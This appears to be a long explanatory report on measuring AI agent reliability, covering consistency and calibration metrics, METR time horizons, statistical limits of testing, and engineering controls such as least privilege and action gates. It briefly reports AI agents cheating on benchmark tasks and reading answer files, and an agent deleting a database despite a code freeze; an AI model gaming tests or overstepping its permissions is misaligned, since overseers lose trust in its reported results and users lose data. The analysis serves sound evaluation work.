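Including safety in the average could raise an agent's overall score even if the agent occasionally causes severe harm. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness, which gives an overall score of 0.85. If it also causes the most severe kind of harm, such as destroying a database, in one of every hundred tasks, its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Including that figure as a fourth part of the average would raise the overall score to about 0.89.

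Reporting safety separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the safety score is an average. An agent that commits a mild violation in 4% of tasks and an agent that commits the worst kind in 1% both score 0.99. The score also compresses differences in severity. An AI judge rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions class exposed personal data as "high", from 6 to 8. The formula then gives every rating above 5.5 and up to 8 the same middle weight of 0.5.

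Pan and colleagues observe that most agent failures tend to be harmless but a few are catastrophic, a pattern that averages describe poorly. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint, so good scores elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it. A buyer would do even better to look at the number of severe violations, which their paper also reports for customer-service tasks.

### The experiment

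Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA's questions require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code before giving a short answer. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The researchers used 165 of its questions. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

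Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where possible. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the supplier's servers. Many products use a higher temperature, so the researchers warn that their results may overstate those products' reliability.

To test robustness, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They renamed data fields and changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". They also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls. The agent may have seen far fewer errors than that, because the procedure in the paper's appendix allows a faulty call up to three automatic retries, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and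 70%. An error would then reach the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o to check the records of each run for broken rules and to assess how severe the violations were.

The published ICML figures replace those of an earlier preprint, which miscalculated outcome consistency, as four readers pointed out. Princeton's *Methodology* gives the old formula, which compared the variance of the runs with the largest variance possible at that success rate. With five runs, it overestimated the variance by 25%, so every task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software changed to zero. An agent that solved a task four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36.

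### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily from the oldest models to the newest, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where an agent chooses from a short list of operations, and hardly at all on GAIA, where it can go anywhere on the web.

Calibration and compliance improved most. Older models often reported high confidence in tasks they had failed, while recent ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, give estimates much closer to their actual success rates. The newest models also break far fewer rules in customer service, though wrong charges and refunds remain their most common violation.

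Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and got worse in some of the latest models. The scores are on the project's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The most accurate agent there succeeds on 80.0% of tasks but scores only 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5, so its confidence is almost no help in deciding which results a person should check. Its Brier score is 0.81 (higher is better here), but it would have scored about 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence every time (1 − 0.8 × 0.2^2 − 0.2 × 0.8^2).

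Consistency also improved little. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. The top-ranked agent scored 0.83, which is roughly what an agent would score over five runs if it always got the same result on four-fifths of its tasks and had an even chance of success on the rest. The agents were better at choosing the same kinds of action in each run than at taking them in the same order, and the varying order makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

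Most agents handled injected faults and changed formats well, but their performance on reworded instructions varied widely. On GAIA, several models became considerably less accurate when the same question was written in a different style. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can start an entirely different search, whereas an airline agent has few operations to choose from.

The main finding, that reliability lags behind accuracy, calls for some caution because the two scales are hard to compare. The least accurate agent on the dashboard fails 83% of its tasks but still has an overall reliability score of 0.69, partly because its robustness score is 0.92. The best overall reliability score is 0.87. Reliability scores start high, so they have less room to rise than accuracy. The separate results for consistency and discrimination are stronger evidence for the finding than the gap between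 the two overall trends.

The dashboard's updated results added OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. As of 25 November 2026, the newest model on the dashboard was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. OpenAI's later flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was not included, so these results can't show whether the pattern still holds for the strongest agents.

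### How far to trust the measurements

The two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, cover a small part of what agents do, and neither involves a coding agent with access to a live database. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could still have revealed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release. In their view, severity analysis would have exposed irreversible actions, and rewording the instructions would have tested whether the agent still obeyed the ban on changes. That is plausible for a test that includes a code freeze, but neither benchmark has one. Five runs per task might also have been too few to catch a rare failure.

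The team also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. The scaffold can greatly affect results, as the team found when it audited the software it had used for GAIA. The agents had been able to access a file containing the correct answers, and they had sometimes gone straight to websites that hosted the answers. The software had also caused every task with an Excel file to fail because a component was missing. The team fixed these problems before publishing the final results. Otherwise, flaws in the test would have looked like properties of the agents in the scores.

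Errors in the tasks have a similar effect. Almost every agent scored better for predictability and safety on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full set of 50. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

A reviewer from outside the team strongly recommended accepting the preprint in a review on PREreview, a site for open peer review. The reviewer questioned the equal weights in the overall score, since a bank would care more about broken rules than about variable running costs. The reviewer also doubted that an agent's own report of its confidence is a sound measure of predictability, and pointed out that an AI judge needs to be reliable itself. The authors accept the concern about the judge. They defend self-reported confidence as the only kind most customers can get, because suppliers don't give customers access to a model's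 internal calculations.

The reviewer's most probing question was whether the metrics overlap, which would make the overall score count the same quality twice. The formulas do create some overlap with accuracy. An agent that always states its true average success rate gets a Brier score of 0.76 if it succeeds 60% of the time and 0.84 if it succeeds 80% of the time, even though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

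Other groups have studied repeated runs with different tasks, which is useful supporting evidence but not a replication. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports tests of 18 models on office tasks in seven business areas. GPT-5.5 did best, with a pass^5 of 52%. Toloka sells AI data and evaluations, and it has never published its test cases, so outsiders can't check the figure.

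### How errors accumulate over long tasks

Most benchmark tasks take an agent minutes. Companies increasingly want agents to work for hours, and over that time even a low error rate can ruin most tasks. If errors are independent and any error spoils the result, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of completing a 100-step task. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need about 99.9% accuracy per step.

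This formula often underestimates an agent's chance of success because agents can notice and repair their mistakes. A coding agent that introduces a bug may see a test fail and fix it. Suppose the agent still makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90% (0.999^100), although the agent is no more accurate at each step.

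The formula can also be too optimistic, since one mistake may lead to others. An agent that writes a wrong assumption into its notes may rely on it for the rest of the task. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became erratic in long conversations in 2023 until the company limited their length. They list how errors accumulate over long sessions as an open research question.

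Recovery also depends on the system around the model. An agent can undo a bad edit if the system keeps old versions, but no agent, however intelligent, can restore a database without a backup. Pan and colleagues want evaluations of agents that act on other systems or keep a memory to cover recoverability and governability (roughly, whether people can stay in control) in addition to the original four qualities. Testers therefore have to run long tasks, because they can't work out the reliability of a long task from the accuracy of its steps.

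### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

METR measures how an agent's success rate changes with the length of a task. It estimates how long each of its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks takes a human expert, runs the agent six times on each, and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. Both horizons describe the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert, not how long it takes the agent.

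In early October 2026, the newest model with both figures in METR's data was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies the values from METR's data file, lists these two estimates:

| Threshold | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 1.6 to 6.7 hours |

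Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the tasks the agent can handle by a factor of about 5.6. Neither task-length estimate is precise. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The 80% figure also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, with a possible range of 0% to 50%.

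An operator who lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised would want a success rate far above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through the two Mythos Preview figures gives a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. The estimate is rough and unreliable as a measurement, but it shows how quickly tasks must get shorter as the required success rate rises.

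The 80% horizon is based on a success rate, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that always solves the same four tasks out of five from one that has an 80% chance on each. It also doesn't show what damage an agent does when it fails. The horizon is therefore better described as a stricter measure of capability than as a measure of reliability.

Even capability has become hard to measure. METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

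On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the account of its findings in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement and has no answer that a computer can check.

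Agents may perform worse in ordinary workplaces than either horizon suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares such forecasts with data OpenAI released about its own use of AI. He argues that the 80% horizon on real work inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy tasks.

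### Will capable agents be reliable anyway?

One objection to the framework is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and is right to report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tasks as models improve.

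Pass^5 is the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task. Among equally accurate agents, it is highest for one that always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the rest, and lowest for one that has the same chance of success on every task. The gap between these extremes depends on the agents' accuracy and disappears at 100%.

| Success rate | Lowest possible pass^5 | Highest possible pass^5 |
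|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

A buyer can infer very little about pass^5 from a 60% success rate, but almost everything from a 99% one. The objection is therefore largely right about consistency for tasks that agents have nearly mastered. The dashboard data supports this. The four most accurate agents all score at least 0.81 for outcome consistency, and only one of the other eleven comes close. That agent is the least accurate of all, and is consistent because it nearly always fails.

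METR's figures also partly support the objection. The 80% horizon rose from about 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview five months later. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, and the doubling time stays at roughly 129 days, as in METR's fit before the November update, the 99% horizon would take about two years to reach today's 80% horizon. Reliability would then follow capability, but with a long delay, and companies are already deploying agents.

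The objection is much weaker for the severity of failures. An agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks still fails 10,000 times in a million, and its success rate doesn't show how bad those failures are. High accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle requests written in a style the benchmark doesn't include. Better models may well be safer and more robust too, as the falling number of rule violations suggests, but only separate measurements of safety and robustness can confirm it.

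### Is consistency always desirable?

Another objection is that some users don't want consistency. Someone who asks an agent for ideas would be disappointed to get the same list every time. An agent that always follows the same steps is easier to audit, but it may get stuck where a more flexible one would find another way. Training a model to be consistent could also discourage the exploration that helps it discover better methods.

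Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each metric to suit their purpose, or leave it out. They single out consistency of actions as a metric that creative work may not need. This seems right, and it helps to separate the result from the method. A customer who is owed a refund should get it every time, but usually has no reason to care whether the agent looked up the purchase or the policy first.

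Some inconsistency also comes from the instructions rather than the agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* treats ambiguous instructions as a possible cause, alongside randomness and changes of plan. If a user asks an agent to "tidy up" a folder, two runs may produce different results that are both reasonable. In that case, a low consistency score may be a reason to write a clearer instruction before looking for a better model.

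Flexible weights create a problem for standards. If suppliers choose their own, each can pick the weights that favour its product, and customers can't compare the scores. Rabanser and colleagues warn that suppliers could raise their scores without fixing the underlying faults, or use a good score to justify releasing an agent too early.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes avoiding this by using most of the same metrics without combining them into a single score. Before testing, the people responsible set a minimum acceptable result for each metric. The report also covers how severe the errors were and how quickly the agent returned to a safe state. A bank could then demand near-perfect rule compliance while setting no minimum for the order of actions, and a supplier could not make up for broken rules with steady running costs.

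## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A bank that sets a minimum result for an agent also has to decide how many test runs it will accept as proof. That number depends mainly on how rare failures are supposed to be. A few thousand runs can support some useful claims, but testing others would take hundreds of thousands of years.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing each task, independently of the others. It then has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n tasks without a failure. After a clean trial, testers can rule out any failure rate so high that the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of doing this well. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

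(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Under an hour |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 7 hours |
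| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 820 years |

If the agent fails once in n test runs, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n. A claim of at most one failure per 1,000 runs then requires about 4,700 test runs, instead of the 3,000 that are enough when the agent never fails.

Good agents can also fail the test through bad luck. If the claim is one failure in 1,000 tasks, an agent that fails one in 2,000 is twice as reliable as it needs to be, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. Developers therefore need either an agent much better than the claim or a longer trial that allows for a few failures.

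For systems that run continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of tasks. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years if only one copy is tested.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that barely met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

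Butler and Finelli also looked for shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from past improvement, since programs usually get more reliable as developers fix bugs. They applied this to data from six programs, assuming that the trend would continue perfectly, and calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed for each program to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Companies that use one AI agent to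 check another have the same problem. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so companies can't calculate the chance of a joint failure by multiplying the agents' failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change a person's beliefs, to examine how much testing a reliability claim needs. If an observer has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer would need to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure to give it an even chance of lasting a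 billion more.

Someone who already has good reasons to trust the program could manage with less testing, but those reasons also need evidence. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all of n projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is far too low for software whose failures could kill people. Aviation controls how developers write software because testing can't establish that failures will be rare enough, but Littlewood and Strigini don't think good practice can establish this either.

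IEC 61508, a later international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Agents can be easier to test than flight software because they may receive inputs much less often. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. A refund agent may handle a few requests an hour, and a company can run hundreds of copies at once. This makes it practical to test a claim of one failure in 10,000 for many agents. Testing is much less practical for rarer failures, because each run takes minutes rather than a fraction of a second, and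 someone must also work out whether each result was right.

### The calculation for self-driving cars

The best-known modern version of the argument comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research organisation RAND Corporation on how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they matched that rate, as reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The rule of three gives the same figure (3 / 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

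But self-driving cars will eventually be involved in deaths, and estimating their death rate takes many more miles than a test with no deaths would. Measuring a rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that test-driving alone could not show the cars were safe enough to release.

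Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would be too few for statistical conclusions. By the rule of three, 10 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were less than about 28 times as deadly as human drivers.

Less severe harm is easier to measure because it happens more often. Fortune's figures for 2013 were 2.29 million injuries in 3 trillion miles. Developers could show that their cars caused injuries no more often than that by driving about 4 million miles without one, roughly a seventieth of the distance they would need for deaths. Similarly, a company can quickly learn how often its agent misreads a request, but learning how often the agent destroys a database takes much longer.

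### What makes agents harder to test

The rule of three assumes that test runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are questionable for AI agents.

Repeated runs of the same task are usually not independent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each. If an agent had passed all 130 runs, the rule would put its failure rate below about 2.3%. But if the agent always got the same result on a given task, the repeats would add no information about other tasks, and the limit would be about 11%. Testers who want to know how an agent handles new requests learn more from adding new tasks than from repeating old ones.

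Test tasks may also differ from real ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a test can predict a program's reliability only if the test inputs are statistically representative of the inputs in use. Suppose a refund agent makes an error on 0.01% of ordinary requests and 5% of disputed ones. If disputes make up 1% of test requests, the agent's error rate in the test will be about 0.06%. If they make up 10% of real requests, its error rate in use will be about 0.5%, more than eight times as high.

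What counts as a pass is also often unclear. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out that developers give agents goals such as "escalate appropriately", which depend on context and are harder to check than a calculation. If the person or AI judge who marks the runs misses one failure in five, a trial of 3,000 runs with no recorded failures supports an upper limit of only about one failure in 800 runs.

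Finally, test evidence no longer applies once the model, prompt or tools change. Littlewood and Strigini observe that even an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one, and that engineers can be confident in the fix only after the program has run for a long time without trouble. Agents that store memories or modify themselves may change without a new release.

Frequent updates therefore limit what a company can learn from experience. If an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and its supplier replaces the model every 60 days, each version completes 60,000 tasks. Even if none of them fail, the company can't show that the version's failure rate is below one in 20,000. Mirto and colleagues found that only 14 of 262 papers on testing agents dealt mainly with whether results remain valid over time.

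### What clustered failures do to the evidence

Pan and colleagues' analysis of self-driving cars in California shows how much these details affect conclusions. Between December 2017 and November 2019, four companies reported 479 disengagements, or occasions when a car left autonomous mode. The companies also recorded their mileage, but public accounts of agent failures rarely include an equivalent measure.

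| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove so much further. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its rate was seven times Waymo's.

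Pan and colleagues used a Poisson model to estimate whether each company was improving. The model assumes that events occur independently at a given rate, and under it Waymo's improvement looked close to statistically significant. But Waymo's disengagements varied from month to month about twice as much as the model predicts, which can happen when failures cluster around a difficult route or a faulty software version. With the extra variation taken into account, the data were compatible with anything from a 5% monthly improvement to a slight deterioration. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear.

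Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. This conclusion covers only these two years and this measure. Disengagements are also a poor proxy for accidents, because a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. In any system, when failure counts have twice the variance they would have if failures were independent, a company needs about twice as much data to reach the same precision. Testing an agent whose failures all follow from a few bad updates could require far more.

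### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl think regulators can still demand numerical proof. In their proposal, an authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain, ε, before testing begins. The domain describes the variations the system must cope with, such as glare on a camera or different ways of phrasing a request. The developer then has to show that the system's failure rate within ε is no higher than δ.

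Their procedure was originally designed for classifiers, such as a network that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian:

1. Testers choose a random set of images that the network classifies correctly.
2. They make many slightly altered copies of each image, within ε.
3. For each copy, they record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
4. They check whether these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and if not, try to transform them so that they do.
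5. They use the curve to estimate how often an alteration would make the network choose a wrong answer.
6. They average the estimates over all the images and add a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is at most δ.

The method produces a claim that others can retest and refute, which most documents about AI risk don't offer. Testers don't need access to the network's internal workings. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the method came within 1% of it in under 16 minutes.

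Very small failure rates can require an impractical amount of testing. Levy and Perl illustrate their method with an emergency braking system and a δ of one in a billion per hour. They calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires at least ln(1/α)/(2δ²) images, where α is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With a δ of one in a billion and an α of 1%, that is about 2.3 × 10^18 images, which would take 73 years to check at a billion images a second. Even a δ of one in 1,000 would require about 1.5 million images at 95% confidence, compared with 3,000 clean runs under the rule of three. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative.

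Fitting a bell curve appears to reduce the testing needed for each image, but it does so by extrapolating beyond the data. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while a sample of 1,000 rarely contains anything beyond three or four. The curve can therefore fit the sample well and still be wrong about how often such rare events occur.

The method also fits agents badly because they produce a series of actions instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers. When researchers added random typing errors to text for language models, the values often failed to follow a bell curve even after transformation. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but the formal guarantee no longer held. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or anything outside ε, and it needs renewing after every material update.

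The proposal's most useful idea for agents is that an authority publishes the limit before the developer tests against it. For a modest limit, testers could count failures in complete runs and apply the rule of three, without assuming a bell curve.

### Can benchmarks validate safety at all?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which Perl also helped to write, is more pessimistic. It argues that benchmarks cannot validate AI safety the way crash tests validate cars. A crash test works because physics connects it to other crashes. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Drug trials similarly rely on theories about how a patient's weight and other traits affect a dose.

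No comparable theory connects a neural network's answers on a test to its answers elsewhere. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. By chance, every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A model that refused only requests containing "help" would get a perfect score, but would give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked without using that word. They conclude that no benchmark, whatever its size, can show how a model will behave in future. They would require human approval for high-risk uses and clear warnings about possible failures for other uses.

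This conclusion is too strong, because a regulator can estimate the failure rate from a random sample without knowing what causes the failures. If the regulator tested the toy on 3,000 conversations drawn at random from those children have with it and found no failures, that would indicate a failure rate of at most about one in 1,000 in similar conversations, however the model arrived at its answers. Dangerous requests without the word "help" would appear in the sample about as often as they do in real life.

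But the objection is correct about most existing benchmarks, whose designers choose the tasks instead of sampling them from real use. It also applies to requests too rare to appear in the sample and to changes in how people use the product. Human approval only partly solves these problems, since reviewers miss errors too.

### Getting more from limited tests

Agents that can do little damage can have modest reliability targets. Suppose a refund agent can pay at most $20, and 3,000 clean runs show that it makes a wrong payment in fewer than one in 1,000 requests. The expected loss is then at most 2 cents per request, which most companies would accept. If the same agent could cause $1 million of damage, keeping the expected loss to 2 cents would require a failure rate of one in 50 million and about 150 million clean runs. Lowering the payment limit is much easier than running that many tests.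 Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power similarly did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

Accelerated testing concentrates on the conditions most likely to cause failures. Pan and colleagues suggest giving agents corrupted memories, faulty tools and opportunities to act on forbidden targets. Such tests are excellent for finding faults, and they can also reduce the number of runs needed to estimate failure rates. If disputed claims make up 1% of requests, 3,000 clean runs on disputes alone show that disputes add less than one failure per 100,000 requests overall. Showing this with randomly chosen requests would take 300,000 runs. However, testers must know how common disputes are and must test ordinary requests separately. Engineers can often assume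 that a bridge that holds a heavy load will hold a light one, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that software lacks such a simple relationship between stress and failure, so an agent that survives extreme conditions may still fail in mild ones.

Staged deployment lets a company collect evidence from real requests while limiting the damage. An agent might begin by proposing refunds for staff to approve, then pay small amounts on its own, and later larger ones. Pan and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that a person confirms, and restricting irreversible actions until the controls have worked in practice. This addresses the problem of unrealistic tests better than any benchmark can. But each stage may bring different requests. Fraudsters who ignore a $20 limit may target a $500 one, so a clean record at the lower limit doesn't settle whether the higher one is safe.

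Retesting after each change prevents a company from relying on outdated evidence. Testing only the parts that a change affects works well for a new tool but saves little when the supplier replaces the whole model. Frequent retesting also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A version that fails exactly one task in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If a supplier submits twenty such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Developers may also adapt an agent to tasks they have seen before, so testers need a supply of new ones.

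### Which claims testing can support

With these methods, a company can reasonably claim that a particular version of its refund agent, with stated tools and permissions, makes a wrong payment in fewer than one in 1,000 requests like those customers sent last month. For a narrow agent that is cheap to run and whose results are easy to check, one in 10,000 is also realistic.

Testing is better at disproving reliability claims than at confirming them. If a supplier says its agent takes a destructive action in one task per million, a single such action in 1,000 representative runs is strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of seeing one would be only about 1 in 1,000 if the claim were true.

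No feasible amount of testing can show that an agent causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours. Tests on ordinary requests also can't show how an agent will respond to attackers, and tests of a general assistant can't cover uses that nobody has thought of yet. An operator who needs assurance against a catastrophic action should therefore withhold the permission that makes it possible, or require the action to pass a check simple enough for engineers to verify separately.

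## Which engineering methods carry over to agents

Engineers limited what machines could do and checked their actions long before AI agents existed. Pan and colleagues arrange these methods into a programme that starts with defining an agent's job and ends with correcting its failures. Each step needs some adjustment to work for agents.

Suppose an online shop's refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month and can pay up to $500 on each. If 1% of requests lead to a wrong refund, the agent makes 100 wrong refunds a month, which cost the shop at most $50,000.

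### Describing the job and its possible failures

The programme begins with the operating envelope. For a pump, this is mostly physical conditions such as temperature and pressure. The refund agent's envelope must also cover the policy documents the agent reads and anything it remembers from earlier conversations. These can change while the agent's software stays the same. If the shop rewrites its returns policy, for example, the agent is working under new conditions.

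Engineers then classify the ways the agent could fail. Pan and colleagues use four levels:

- Component failures occur in the model, its data or the supporting software. The model may make a wrong prediction, or a search may return an outdated document.
- Operational-loop failures occur in the agent's cycle of reading, planning and acting. It may pick the wrong tool, skip a check or retry without end.
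- Conduct failures are actions that exceed the agent's authority or break rules on honesty, privacy or safety.
- Network and governance failures come from the way several agents work together, or from the way an organisation supervises them.

One accident can involve several levels, and each level calls for different fixes. Better training in following rules won't help an agent that correctly applies an outdated policy. Loop and conduct failures are the hardest to tell apart. An agent that skips a required check but happens to pay the right customer has failed only in its loop. If it skips the check and pays someone it had no authority to pay, it has also failed in its conduct.

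Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) turns this classification into a working table. For each possible failure, engineers write down the causes, the signs that would reveal it, and the controls that could prevent or limit it. Part of the table for the refund agent might look like this:

| Failure | Level | Possible cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies last year's returns policy | Component | Outdated page in the search index | Refund cites a replaced version | Check the version before paying |
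| Pays the same refund twice | Operational loop | Agent retries after the payment system times out | Two payments for one order | Allow one refund per item |
| Pays into a stranger's account | Conduct | Permissions too broad | Recipient differs from the buyer | Pay only to the original payment method |
| A checking agent approves everything | Network and governance | Both agents use the same model | Approval rate close to 100% | Add a check that works differently |

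Engineers often rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first. This is risky for agents. A wrong refund might score 3 × 8 × 3 = 72, and a leak of customers' bank details 9 × 2 × 4 = 72, although one leak could cost more than years of wrong refunds. The frequency ratings are also closer to guesses for agents than for pumps, whose makers have decades of repair records. It is safer to deal with the most severe failures first, whatever their score.

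### Permissions, gates and reversible actions

An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. The refund agent needs to read orders and pay refunds, but not to change prices or delete customer records. The $500 cap limits the damage from one refund, but an agent stuck in a loop could pay $500 over and over, so the shop should also cap the daily total.

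Permissions get harder to control when one agent passes work to another, because each handoff may blur what the user originally allowed. Pan and colleagues recommend checking every consequential action against the original authorisation instead of a summary passed along by agents.

Many wrong refunds fall within the agent's permissions. For instance, a $300 refund for an item the customer never returned is under the cap. An action gate can check each refund before the money moves. If the gate stops 90% of the wrong refunds, 10 remain each month and cost at most $5,000 in total.

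Factories have long used similar devices. An interlock stops a saw when someone opens the cover, but it only has to detect one physical condition. A gate for an agent may have to judge whether a decision is correct, which is much harder.

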